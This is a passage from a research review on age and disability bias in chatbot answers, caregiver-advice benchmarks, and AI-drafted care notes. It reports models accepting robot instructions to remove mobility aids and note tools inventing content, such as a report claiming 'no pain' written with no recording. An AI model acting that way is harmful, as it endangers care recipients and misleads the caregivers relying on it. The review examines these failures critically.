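> That must have been frightening. Has it happened before? Plenty of people leave a pan on once. You could ask your mother what happened and what she'd like to do about it. Some stoves switch themselves off, and she might prefer one to giving up cooking. If she has been forgetting other things too, I'd encourage her to see a doctor.

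The son mentions Ruth's age and arthritis, neither of which explains the pan, and assumes that he should decide whether she cooks. The answer about the stove knobs leaves all of this unchallenged and even suggests distracting her, as one might a toddler. The answer about the self-switching stove addresses the same danger but gives Ruth a say.

The son could still be right. If Ruth had advanced dementia and had started three fires, taking the knobs off might be the best thing to do. The chatbot can't tell from his message, so it has a good reason to ask.

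Akhras and colleagues tested how GPT-4o handles prejudiced questions, although theirs were questions a doctor might ask. Besides their paired questions about dying patients, they wrote 100 adversarial ones, which often started from a biased premise. One asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to specialists, considering that pain is natural with aging. GPT-4o recommended referral but agreed that pain "can be a natural part of aging". Three specialists rated the answers and often disagreed with one another. About a third of their ratings identified bias, most often because GPT-4o had not challenged a biased premise. Ordinary questions would probably produce less bias, since these were designed to provoke it.

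### A checklist of 29 questions

*RubRIX*, released in January 2026, is a checklist of 29 yes-or-no questions about chatbot answers to people caring for someone with dementia. Most of them concern inaccurate information, overconfidence, missed signs of distress or danger, and agreeing too readily with a caregiver's harmful beliefs. Six concern bias and stigma:

| Bias or stigma about | Examples on the checklist |
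|---|---|
| People with dementia | Infantilizing or dehumanizing language, "demented", presenting the person as a burden |
| Caregivers | Blaming them, suggesting they are inadequate, expecting martyrdom |
| Gender | Assuming that caregivers are women, appealing to a wife's or daughter's duty |
| Culture, ethnicity or religion | Assuming a Western family, ignoring other customs of care |
| Age | Ageist assumptions about ability, value or needs, patronizing older adults |
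| Symptoms | Treating them as moral failings, "difficult behaviors", focusing on deficits |

The researchers collected 10,321 posts from ALZConnected, a forum run by the Alzheimer's Association, and 10,017 from a Reddit forum for caregivers of all kinds. They had six models respond: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and four small open models, two of them specialized in medicine. The prompt asked for empathy and kindness, so a caregiver who typed a question without that instruction might have received a blunter answer. GPT-5-nano then judged the answers against the checklist.

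Three of the researchers checked 150 of these judgments and agreed with 88.67% of them. That is exactly 133 out of 150, so they probably counted whole answers, which would make the agreement good. The same rate on individual questions would mean little, because GPT-5-nano found a fault on only 4% to 12% of them, depending on the model. A judge that never found a fault might have agreed with the researchers about as often.

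*RubRIX* doesn't report how often each fault occurred, so we can't tell how many answers infantilized the person with dementia or assumed that the caregiver was a woman. The overall scores work out to between one and four faults per answer, but these could be any of the 29 kinds.

### Longer conversations

Some problems may appear only after a caregiver has used a chatbot for weeks. *InvisibleBench*, released in November 2025, tests for them with 17 scripted conversations of 3 to more than 20 caregiver messages each. The longest simulate several sessions, up to months apart. Ali Madad, who created the test, ran it on DeepSeek Chat v3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the results. His main finding was that all four models often missed signs of a crisis, such as hints of suicide.

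Bias lowers a model's "belonging" score, which ranged from 64% for GPT-4o Mini to 92% for DeepSeek. A model gains points for recognizing the caregiver's feelings and limits, sharing decisions and suggesting realistic sources of help, and loses points for stereotyping, blame and domineering language. A low score could therefore come from a stereotype or from a useless suggestion. Madad reports that GPT-4o Mini made assumptions about social class and used domineering language, and that Gemini and Claude sometimes stereotyped people, but he gives no separate results for age or disability.

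The test mostly measures bias against the caregiver. In one example, a chatbot recommends respite care at $30 an hour to a woman whose household earns $35,000 a year. In another, a woman asks about her 78-year-old mother, who has Alzheimer's disease and forgets her pills. The chatbot fails the test because it recommends times for the doses, but it scores 90 out of 100 for belonging. It gives five replies and never suggests talking to the mother about her pills.

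Madad also writes that cultural bias compounds as a conversation goes on, but his table of typical failures at each conversation length doesn't include stereotyping, so the test provides little support for the claim. He planned to compare the scores with human ratings but had not yet done so.

### More sympathy and less information

*InvisibleBench* also cites the CoRUS study for the claim that models treat people in vulnerable roles differently, giving patients and caregivers 17% more supportive language and 19% less specific knowledge than practitioners. Both figures appear in the CoRUS abstract, but the paper's results section shows that they come from a different comparison.

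The paper is by Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, and it concerns recovery from opioid addiction, not old age or dementia. They took 5,107 questions from a Reddit forum and removed any sign of who was asking. A model then rewrote each question as if it came from a patient, a caregiver or a practitioner. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered all the versions, and a program scored the answers for support and knowledge. These are the average changes compared with answers to the questions that gave no role:

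| Person asking | Support | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | +15% | −15% |
| Caregiver | +19% | −23% |
| Practitioner | −9% | No significant change |

The 17% and 19% figures are averages for patients and caregivers, measured against a question with no role. Practitioners got 9% less support than that baseline, so patients and caregivers got about 29% more support than practitioners (1.17 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.29). The gap in knowledge stays at about a fifth.

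The term "specific knowledge" is also a little misleading, because Kaur and colleagues measured how much guidance an answer contained but not how specific or accurate it was.

Some of the extra sympathy is just good manners. In the paper's opening example, the caregiver says she feels helpless watching her son suffer, and a kind person would respond to that before listing medications. The loss of information is more worrying, and it resembles the missing equations that Upadhyay and colleagues found in answers to disabled users. It could affect the care recipient even though it doesn't stereotype her. If a chatbot comforts Ruth's son but doesn't tell him that some stoves turn off automatically, he may well take the knobs off hers.

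### Rewriting answers with the checklist

*RubRIX* also used its checklist to improve the answers. GPT-5-nano listed the faults it had found, quoted the passages and recommended changes. The model that had written the answer then revised it, and GPT-5-nano scored the new version. The table converts the scores into the average number of faults per answer, out of a possible 29.

| Model | Dementia forum, before and after | General forum, before and after |
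|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 → 0.03 | 1.5 → 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5 → 0.05 | 1.2 → 0.05 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5 → 0.3 | 3.5 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 → 0.9 | 1.5 → 1.2 |
| Medichat | 2.3 → 1.2 | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| MedAlpaca | 3.2 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 1.5 |

According to the abstract, rewriting reduced faults by 45% to 98% across models, but the reported scores for the general forum fell by only about 17% for Medichat and 20% for Qwen.

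Faults in the bias and stigma category fell by at least 83% on the dementia forum and 77% on the general forum. But as with the Special Olympics ratio, we can't tell how much this matters without the starting rates.

The design also favors large improvements, because each model received a list of its faults and the same judge then looked for those faults again. The researchers didn't test whether the models would have removed some of the faults if asked to revise their answers without the list.

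A comparison by clinicians of 50 answers before and after rewriting is better evidence, and its results were less dramatic. The clinicians found modest but consistent improvements in empathy and in acknowledging the caregiver's distress. Some of the rewritten answers contained errors. One mentioned a "sunshine list" that would get a resident more privileges at a care facility, but such a list may not exist.

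### Wording or assumption

*RubRIX* prints three abridged pairs of original and rewritten answers, which suggest that rewriting can change an answer's content as well as its wording. In one pair, the caregiver had mentioned that their father talked of killing himself. GPT-4o-mini's original answer discussed pain medication and catheters, while the rewritten one told the caregiver to take the threat seriously and explained when to call for help.

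In another pair, a woman with dementia kept trying to "go home". MedAlpaca first replied that she was "not in her right mind" and belonged in a nursing home, which resembles the loss of self in Sudowrite's dementia fiction. The rewritten reply advised the caregiver to tell her "I know you want to go home" and gently steer her toward something comforting. It is much kinder and no longer recommends a nursing home. But the printed part still presents her wish as something to manage, and doesn't suggest finding out whether she is cold, bored or in pain.

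The third pair concerns a father with late-stage dementia who lived alone and didn't want to move to assisted living. Claude originally told the family to go ahead with the move "regardless of his stated preferences". The new version called the situation complex and recommended a professional assessment, which mostly replaced the family's judgment with a professional's. It was less directive, but in the printed part Claude doesn't suggest asking the father why he objects or what would make a move bearable.

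The checklist may explain this, since none of its 29 questions is about whether an answer takes the care recipient's wishes into account. The answer about Ruth's stove could probably pass after a light edit: "Taking the knobs off the stove may be the safest option. Every family is different, so consider talking to her doctor." This version drops the ageist phrase and has a modest tone, but it would still leave Ruth unable to cook.

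The items can also conflict, since "deficit-focused language" counts as ableist but missing a danger to the person with dementia is also a fault. A daughter may need to hear that her father can no longer tell when food has gone bad. A model that learned to avoid mentioning deficits might leave that out, or overcorrect with the kind of praise that Bombieri and colleagues found in generated posts.

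A fairer test of the remedy would examine the advice instead of the language. Readers who didn't know which version they had could record what each answer tells the caregiver to do, and whether any of it involves asking the care recipient. Rewriting would have changed only the wording if it removed "at her age" from most answers but they still advised taking the knobs off just as often.

### Who wrote the checklist

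Researchers and two clinicians, one of them a neuropsychologist who works with people with dementia and their caregivers, developed the checklist. Family caregivers contributed through their forum posts, but the paper describes no role for people with dementia. Madad's plans for checking *InvisibleBench* include a crisis counselor, a social worker and a specialist in supporting family caregivers, but no care recipients.

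The focus on caregivers also affected how the researchers used theory. They based the checklist on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethic of care, in which "responsiveness" concerns how the care recipient responds to the care. On the checklist, responsiveness became a set of questions about whether the chatbot agrees too readily with the caregiver, which are useful but no longer about the care recipient.

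A follow-up study with the same focus, *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), had three models take on four roles to answer 5,000 questions from dementia caregivers. The "Coach" role, for example, was to name one immediate action and then a few next steps, while "Listen" was to reflect the caregiver's feelings without giving advice. None of the role instructions told the models to consider what the person with dementia wanted.

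Goel and colleagues then had 125 members of the public rate some of the answers. Coach answers got the highest average rating, 3.81 out of 5, and Listen answers the lowest, 3.10. The researchers conclude that people prefer directive and informative answers even though these contain more of the faults on the checklist. The claim about faults is partly true of Coach answers but mostly untrue of Inform answers, which people liked nearly as much. Compared with answers given with no assigned role, Coach answers had more faults in two of the three models, while Inform answers had fewer in 8 of 12 comparisons.

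If caregivers share this preference for firm instructions, training chatbots on their ratings could make the problem worse. Ruth's son might well give the stove-knob answer five stars, while Ruth would probably rate it lower. People in the early stages of dementia could also judge such answers and help write the checklist, perhaps adding a question about whether the answer suggests talking to the person it concerns.

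## Harms to older and disabled people and to care workers

Most of the harm that people fear from stereotyped text would happen when somebody reads it, thinks a little differently because of it, and then treats an older or disabled person worse. If a chatbot tells a man that his mother shouldn't cook, for example, she loses the use of her stove only if he believes the answer, or at least takes it as permission, and then removes the knobs. Older and disabled people also read generated text themselves, and it could hurt or discourage them directly. Researchers have tested many of these steps, but mostly one at a time and often with other groups. No study appears to have traced a stereotype from generated text to its effect on somebody's care.

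### Does generated text change what people think?

The closest experiments are about gender. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the traits that fitted each one, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 had written the advice, a description of about 30 words based on three traits the researchers chose. Some participants got feminine traits for women and masculine traits for men, some got the reverse, and others got neutral traits.

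Even without advice, participants stereotyped the strangers a little. Stereotyped advice made them do it more, and reversed advice led them to choose more masculine traits for the women than for the men. Every trait had a rating for how masculine or feminine people consider it, so Allan and colleagues could calculate how much of the AI's slant participants adopted:

$$\text{share adopted}=\frac{\text{gap between the traits participants chose for men and for women}}{\text{gap between the traits the AI recommended for men and for women}}$$

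In the third experiment, which used GPT-3.5's descriptions, the share was 0.51 for stereotyped advice and 0.45 for reversed advice. In the second, which highlighted traits without a description, the shares were 0.46 and 0.29. Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotypes spread more easily than challenges to them. But the numerator includes the stereotypes that participants already had, so advice that was equally persuasive in both directions could also produce this gap. For example, if existing stereotypes were worth 0.085 and the advice moved everyone by 0.375 in whichever direction it pointed, the shares would be 0.375 + 0.085 = 0.46 and 0.375 − 0.085 = 0.29, the same as in the second experiment.

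Participants knew nothing about each person except their face, and they could see the advice while they answered. The results therefore apply more to an official reading a summary about a stranger than to a person reading a story. They don't show that anyone's views of women had changed by the next day. All the faces were also young and white.

There is some evidence that a biased AI can affect people's judgments after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who classified tissue images with a biased AI's help went on making its errors without it.

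Other experiments had people write with a biased model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant's opinion affected both their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same with 2,582 people, most of whom didn't notice the bias. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, warning people before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

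*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. People spent much of their time judging the AI's suggestions, which left less time to come up with ideas. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A care worker who edits an AI-generated note is in much the same position.

Reading a model's text probably influences people less than writing with its suggestions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Opinions about policy may also be easier to change than prejudices. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which examples that contradicted a stereotype changed people's implicit biases only briefly. If examples that fit a stereotype also have only brief effects, a few stories about frail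 grandmothers would do little lasting damage.

*Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?* tested generated stories with 321 college students in a program meant to reduce political hostility. Listening to five stories was associated with warmer attitudes toward the other side, an effect that seemed to depend on identifying with the characters. But adding more descriptive and emotive language produced no greater change than in the control group, and a story requested as entertainment may have less effect than one designed to change minds.

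### Do readers discount what an AI writes?

The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that people rate creative writing lower when they learn that AI was involved. The penalty may be small, though. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,682 people rated six short stories. They rated the AI-generated stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones, and rated the AI-generated stories another 3% higher when they thought a person had written them.

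A reader who finds Margaret's story dull can still conclude from it that ambition is unusual at her age. Much generated text, such as a care note that a nurse has signed, is also not labeled as generated.

*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) provides better evidence of discounting. It used statements about gender from Google's autocomplete, and readers who knew nothing about the source agreed with these less than with unbiased statements by people. So readers reject some stereotypes on their content alone. "Ruth is a sweet soul who never complains" would be harder to reject because it sounds like a compliment.

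People also resist an AI's judgment fairly often. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds 33% of the time. A social worker who gave way that often would still pass on a good deal of bias.

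### Wording in records and medical decisions

The step from a written record to a clinician's decision is the best tested. Goddu and colleagues surveyed 413 medical students and residents, giving them one of two notes about a hypothetical patient (Physician's Weekly, 2018). According to *When Words Shape Care*, the patient had sickle cell disease, and the stigmatizing note used the word "sickler". In the corrected figures (*Correction to: Do Words Matter?*, 2019), readers of the stigmatizing note scored 20.3 for their attitude to the patient, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note, and treated his pain less aggressively (4.7 against 5.3).

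Experience evidently doesn't guarantee a more skeptical reading of the notes. Residents had more negative attitudes than students after reading either one, and one of the researchers told HCPLive that the influence of colleagues might be the reason.

Huang and colleagues found a similar result when models read the notes, so this step seems well supported for hostile wording. Kind wording might work differently, but neither experiment tested this. For example, a reader could give more help to a woman whose notes describe her as sweet and uncomplaining than to a man whose notes call him difficult, but consult her less about that help.

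Patients can also be harmed by reading their own records, whatever their doctor decides. According to *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians in the United States have had to offer patients access to their notes since 2021, and about 10% of patients who read their notes felt judged or offended.

Defenders of these tools could argue that models only repeat what people already write, and for medical records this is a good argument. Park, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, read 600 notes by 138 physicians and found stereotyping and disapproval as well as compliments. Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is vary widely. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language* found it in 1 of 40 admission notes, while *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via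 In-Context Learning* cites rates of 42.8% to 59.1% for some types of note. Either way, a generated note replaces a human one that may not have been neutral, so the harm is only the difference between them. In the Californian clinics that Zhou and colleagues studied, the generated drafts contained slightly fewer of the listed terms than the notes clinicians signed.

The argument is weaker when models exaggerate, as they did by removing nearly all the male nurses. It also doesn't account for scale. Twenty social workers have different prejudices, some of which cancel out, but if they all use one model, the same slant can enter every record.

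Some associations are harmless even when a model repeats them constantly. *StereoTales* (2026), a study in which people rated patterns in generated stories, gives the example of characters over 65 being retired more often.

### What stereotypes do to older people

Older people can come to believe stereotypes about themselves. In *Longevity Increased by Positive Self-Perceptions of Aging*, Levy and colleagues (2002) studied 660 Americans aged 50 and over. Those who had felt more positive about their own aging up to 23 years earlier lived 7.5 years longer. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for health, money and loneliness. But attitudes probably account for only part of those years, because healthy people have more reason to feel positive about aging and no survey measures health completely.

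Experiments avoid this problem, though they last minutes instead of decades. Lamont, Swift and Abrams (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Age-Based Stereotype Threat*, combined studies in which older people were reminded of age stereotypes before a test, often of memory. On average, the reminder lowered performance by 0.28 standard deviations. At that size, a person who got the reminder would do worse than one who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect. Stereotypes lowered performance more than factual statements about aging did, which gives some support for distinguishing need from stereotype in generated text.

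The true effect may be smaller, since journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* cites a review suggesting that the typical correlation in psychology may be no larger than 0.10 after correcting for this. At 0.10, one variable accounts for 1% of the variation in the other. The article argues that small biases still matter when models repeat them in billions of conversations. They might, but hearing again that old people are forgetful may have little effect on someone who has heard it for decades.

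None of these experiments used generated text. The closest equivalent would be a chatbot that answers a 79-year-old's question about her phone by saying that technology gets harder at her age.

### When a question mentions disability

Chatbots can also harm disabled people directly by giving them worse answers. *AccessEval* put 234 ordinary questions to 21 models, along with 2,106 versions that each mentioned one of nine kinds of disability. Another model judged the answers for accuracy, relevance and completeness. GPT-4o's answers were at least 5% worse for 49% of the questions that mentioned a disability, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were for 29%.

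These percentages should be compared with what chance could produce. If mentioning a disability had no effect and scores varied at random, nearly half the answers could still get worse, and about as many would improve. *AccessEval*'s main results don't include how many improved. On its two measures of tone, 47% to 62% of answers got worse, depending on the model, which is often not far from chance.

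Tests on average scores provide better support. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers to questions about visual impairment were significantly worse on all three measures. However, at least one of the published figures must be wrong, because the largest test statistic has the least significant p-value. Some of the drop may come from harder questions. For example, giving advice on teaching a child at home requires more knowledge if the child has a vision impairment.

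The individual mistakes are more convincing than the totals. Llama suggested wheelchair accommodations to people with visual impairments. It also suggested Braille and screen readers to people with hearing impairments, though it would not suggest Braille to a hearing person. This does harm even if nobody holds a prejudice, because a deaf person who follows the advice wastes time and money.

### Disabled job applicants

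In *ABLEIST*, six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software engineer. GPT-5 checked most of the 2,820 conversations for eight kinds of harm. At least one appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, and conversations about some disabled candidates contained up to 58 times as much harm as those about candidates with no stated identity.

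Only 60 conversations were about a candidate with no stated identity. One harmful conversation in 60 is 1.7%, and 58 times that is 97%, so the 58-fold ratio could depend on a single conversation. Several of the harms, such as treating everyone with the same diagnosis as alike, are also hard to inflict on someone who isn't disabled.

The definitions in *ABLEIST* are broad enough to include some sensible remarks. A manager who asks whether a candidate's disability would stop him from monitoring students is plainly doubting his competence. But *ABLEIST* also counts an offer of assistive technology and a dedicated assistant as "ability saviorism". Some candidates would want exactly that, and many countries require employers to make adjustments. A better test would be whether the managers plan to ask the candidate if he wants this help.

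Two common safety filters, Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged none of this. This result is useful even if the 99.7% figure is too high, because a company that relied on those filters would conclude it had no problem.

The main figures measure what the managers said rather than whom they hired, so they are evidence of representational harm. For allocational harm, *ABLEIST* cites a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues, which found disability bias when GPT models screened resumes.

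### How disabled people judge the output

The most direct evidence of representational harm comes from the people the text describes. *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (Li, Kamaraj and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an early study by Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) in which disabled people assessed replies from LaMDA, a Google chatbot model. Participants recognized prejudices they regularly met elsewhere, including the assumption that disabled people want to be fixed and the use of disabled people as inspiration for others.

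Later judgments have varied more. Disabled readers, for example, disagreed about Emily's pride in her coffee. The four experts who reviewed *ABLEIST*'s definitions all had experience of disability, but each marked only five conversations, too few to reveal much such disagreement. There seem to be no comparable studies of how older people judge generated portrayals of themselves.

### Robots near people with mobility aids

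A robot run by a language model could hurt someone directly, without first changing a reader's opinion. In the audit by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, language models accepted instructions for a robot to take away people's mobility aids. Someone who can't stand without a walker could fall or be stuck in a chair for hours. However, the researchers tested only the models' answers, and a working robot might have other safeguards.

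Few care recipients currently face this danger. An article in scilog about a care project at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, describes many large robot projects as impractical. The project's researchers asked residents and care workers what would help them, then developed smaller tools, including one that writes care notes.

### Who corrects the notes

Some of the best evidence on harm to care workers comes from Koeszegi (2026), which reports on 15 months of work in Austrian nursing homes with 24 care workers and 19 residents. The researchers recorded 40 real care interactions and used a language model to turn them into notes. Every note contained something useful, but there were also inaccuracies, irrelevant material and incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference isn't necessarily a stereotype, but a model that has to guess why an old woman didn't eat may well guess illness.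 It might record "poor appetite" when she skipped lunch because her daughter was bringing cake.

A follow-up study, *From Generic to Personalized* (Kletter and Koeszegi, 2026), found one source of the errors. Care workers wore a recorder on their clothing that picked up their own voices clearly, but residents tended to speak more softly, and the software often confused the two speakers. In eight reports, an average of 27% of the lines contained information about the worker, and most of these lines mixed it up with information about the resident. For example, if an aide says she is exhausted, the record could say that the resident is.

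The tool used Gemma 3, a later generation of the model in which Rickman found gender differences. Kletter and Koeszegi didn't test for these.

Care workers had to correct the notes, and two of them rated 17 reports. Half of the reports needed no more than about one edit for every five words, but one result suggests that a lightly edited report isn't necessarily good. When the computer ran out of memory, the model wrote a report with no recording to work from. It included claims that the resident had no complaints, pain or change of mood. The care worker still rated the report 4 out of 5, called 90% of it usable and added positive comments.

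A resident in pain could go untreated because of a note like that. Kletter and Koeszegi suggest that the worker approved it because nothing in it was obviously wrong. Many of the care workers speak German as a second language, and the researchers think they may hesitate to change text that reads better than their own. The corrected reports did contain new spelling and grammar mistakes. The worker may also have lacked time, and a study of only two workers is too small to separate these explanations.

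Care workers may still take the blame for a tool's errors. When the New Zealand company Metlifecare introduced a commercial note-taking tool in its care homes, its press release, published by Scoop, stated that nurses "retain full responsibility" for reviewing and approving the notes. A nurse who was in the room is the obvious person to check them, but she then answers for sentences she didn't write, and some errors are hard to spot. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three such tools, found that they filled gaps with invented details instead of marking them as unknown. One replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

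Recording also exposes workers' personal information. Kletter and Koeszegi used past recordings to build a profile of one care worker to help the model tell the speakers apart. The profile included her marital status, relatives, pet and signs of exhaustion. They propose letting workers edit their profiles, which would help, but an aide may not want her employer's software to have such a profile at all.

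### Are the tools worth it?

Care workers do benefit from these tools. Metlifecare (2026) reports that 12 nurses tried its tool for four months and noticed that they spent less time on paperwork and had more time for residents. The claim is plausible, though the company has an interest in making it. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, nurses dictated their notes at the bedside, and invented content was rare, at 2.51%. Use of the tool doubled in six months although it was optional, which suggests that it did not make nurses' work harder.

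Dictation also avoids mixing up speakers, because only the nurse is talking and the nurse decides what belongs in the note. But the resident's own words are included only if the nurse repeats them. If the time saved goes into conversation with residents, as Metlifecare says, a few clumsy phrases in the record could be a reasonable trade-off, but an unnoticed error such as "no pain" would not be.

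### Portrayals and pay

Some critics fear that, over time, stories that present care as natural kindness help to keep care work badly paid. If people think that looking after others comes naturally to women, they may not see it as a skill worth paying for.

Care work pays less than comparable work. In *Wages of Virtue*, England, Budig and Folbre (2002) followed young American workers and found that care jobs paid less, even after allowing for education, experience and the demands of the job. The gap remained when they compared what the same person earned in care and in other jobs. Men in care jobs earned less too, as we would expect if people undervalue the work itself and not just the women who do it.

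But other explanations also fit these figures. Governments and families with tight budgets pay for much of the care, and some people accept lower wages for work they find meaningful. The gap also existed long before chatbots, so generated stories could at most help maintain it. Nobody appears to have tested whether portrayals of care workers affect their wages. Researchers could start by giving people two descriptions of the same nanny, one praising her kindness and one mentioning her first-aid certificate, and asking what she should earn per hour.
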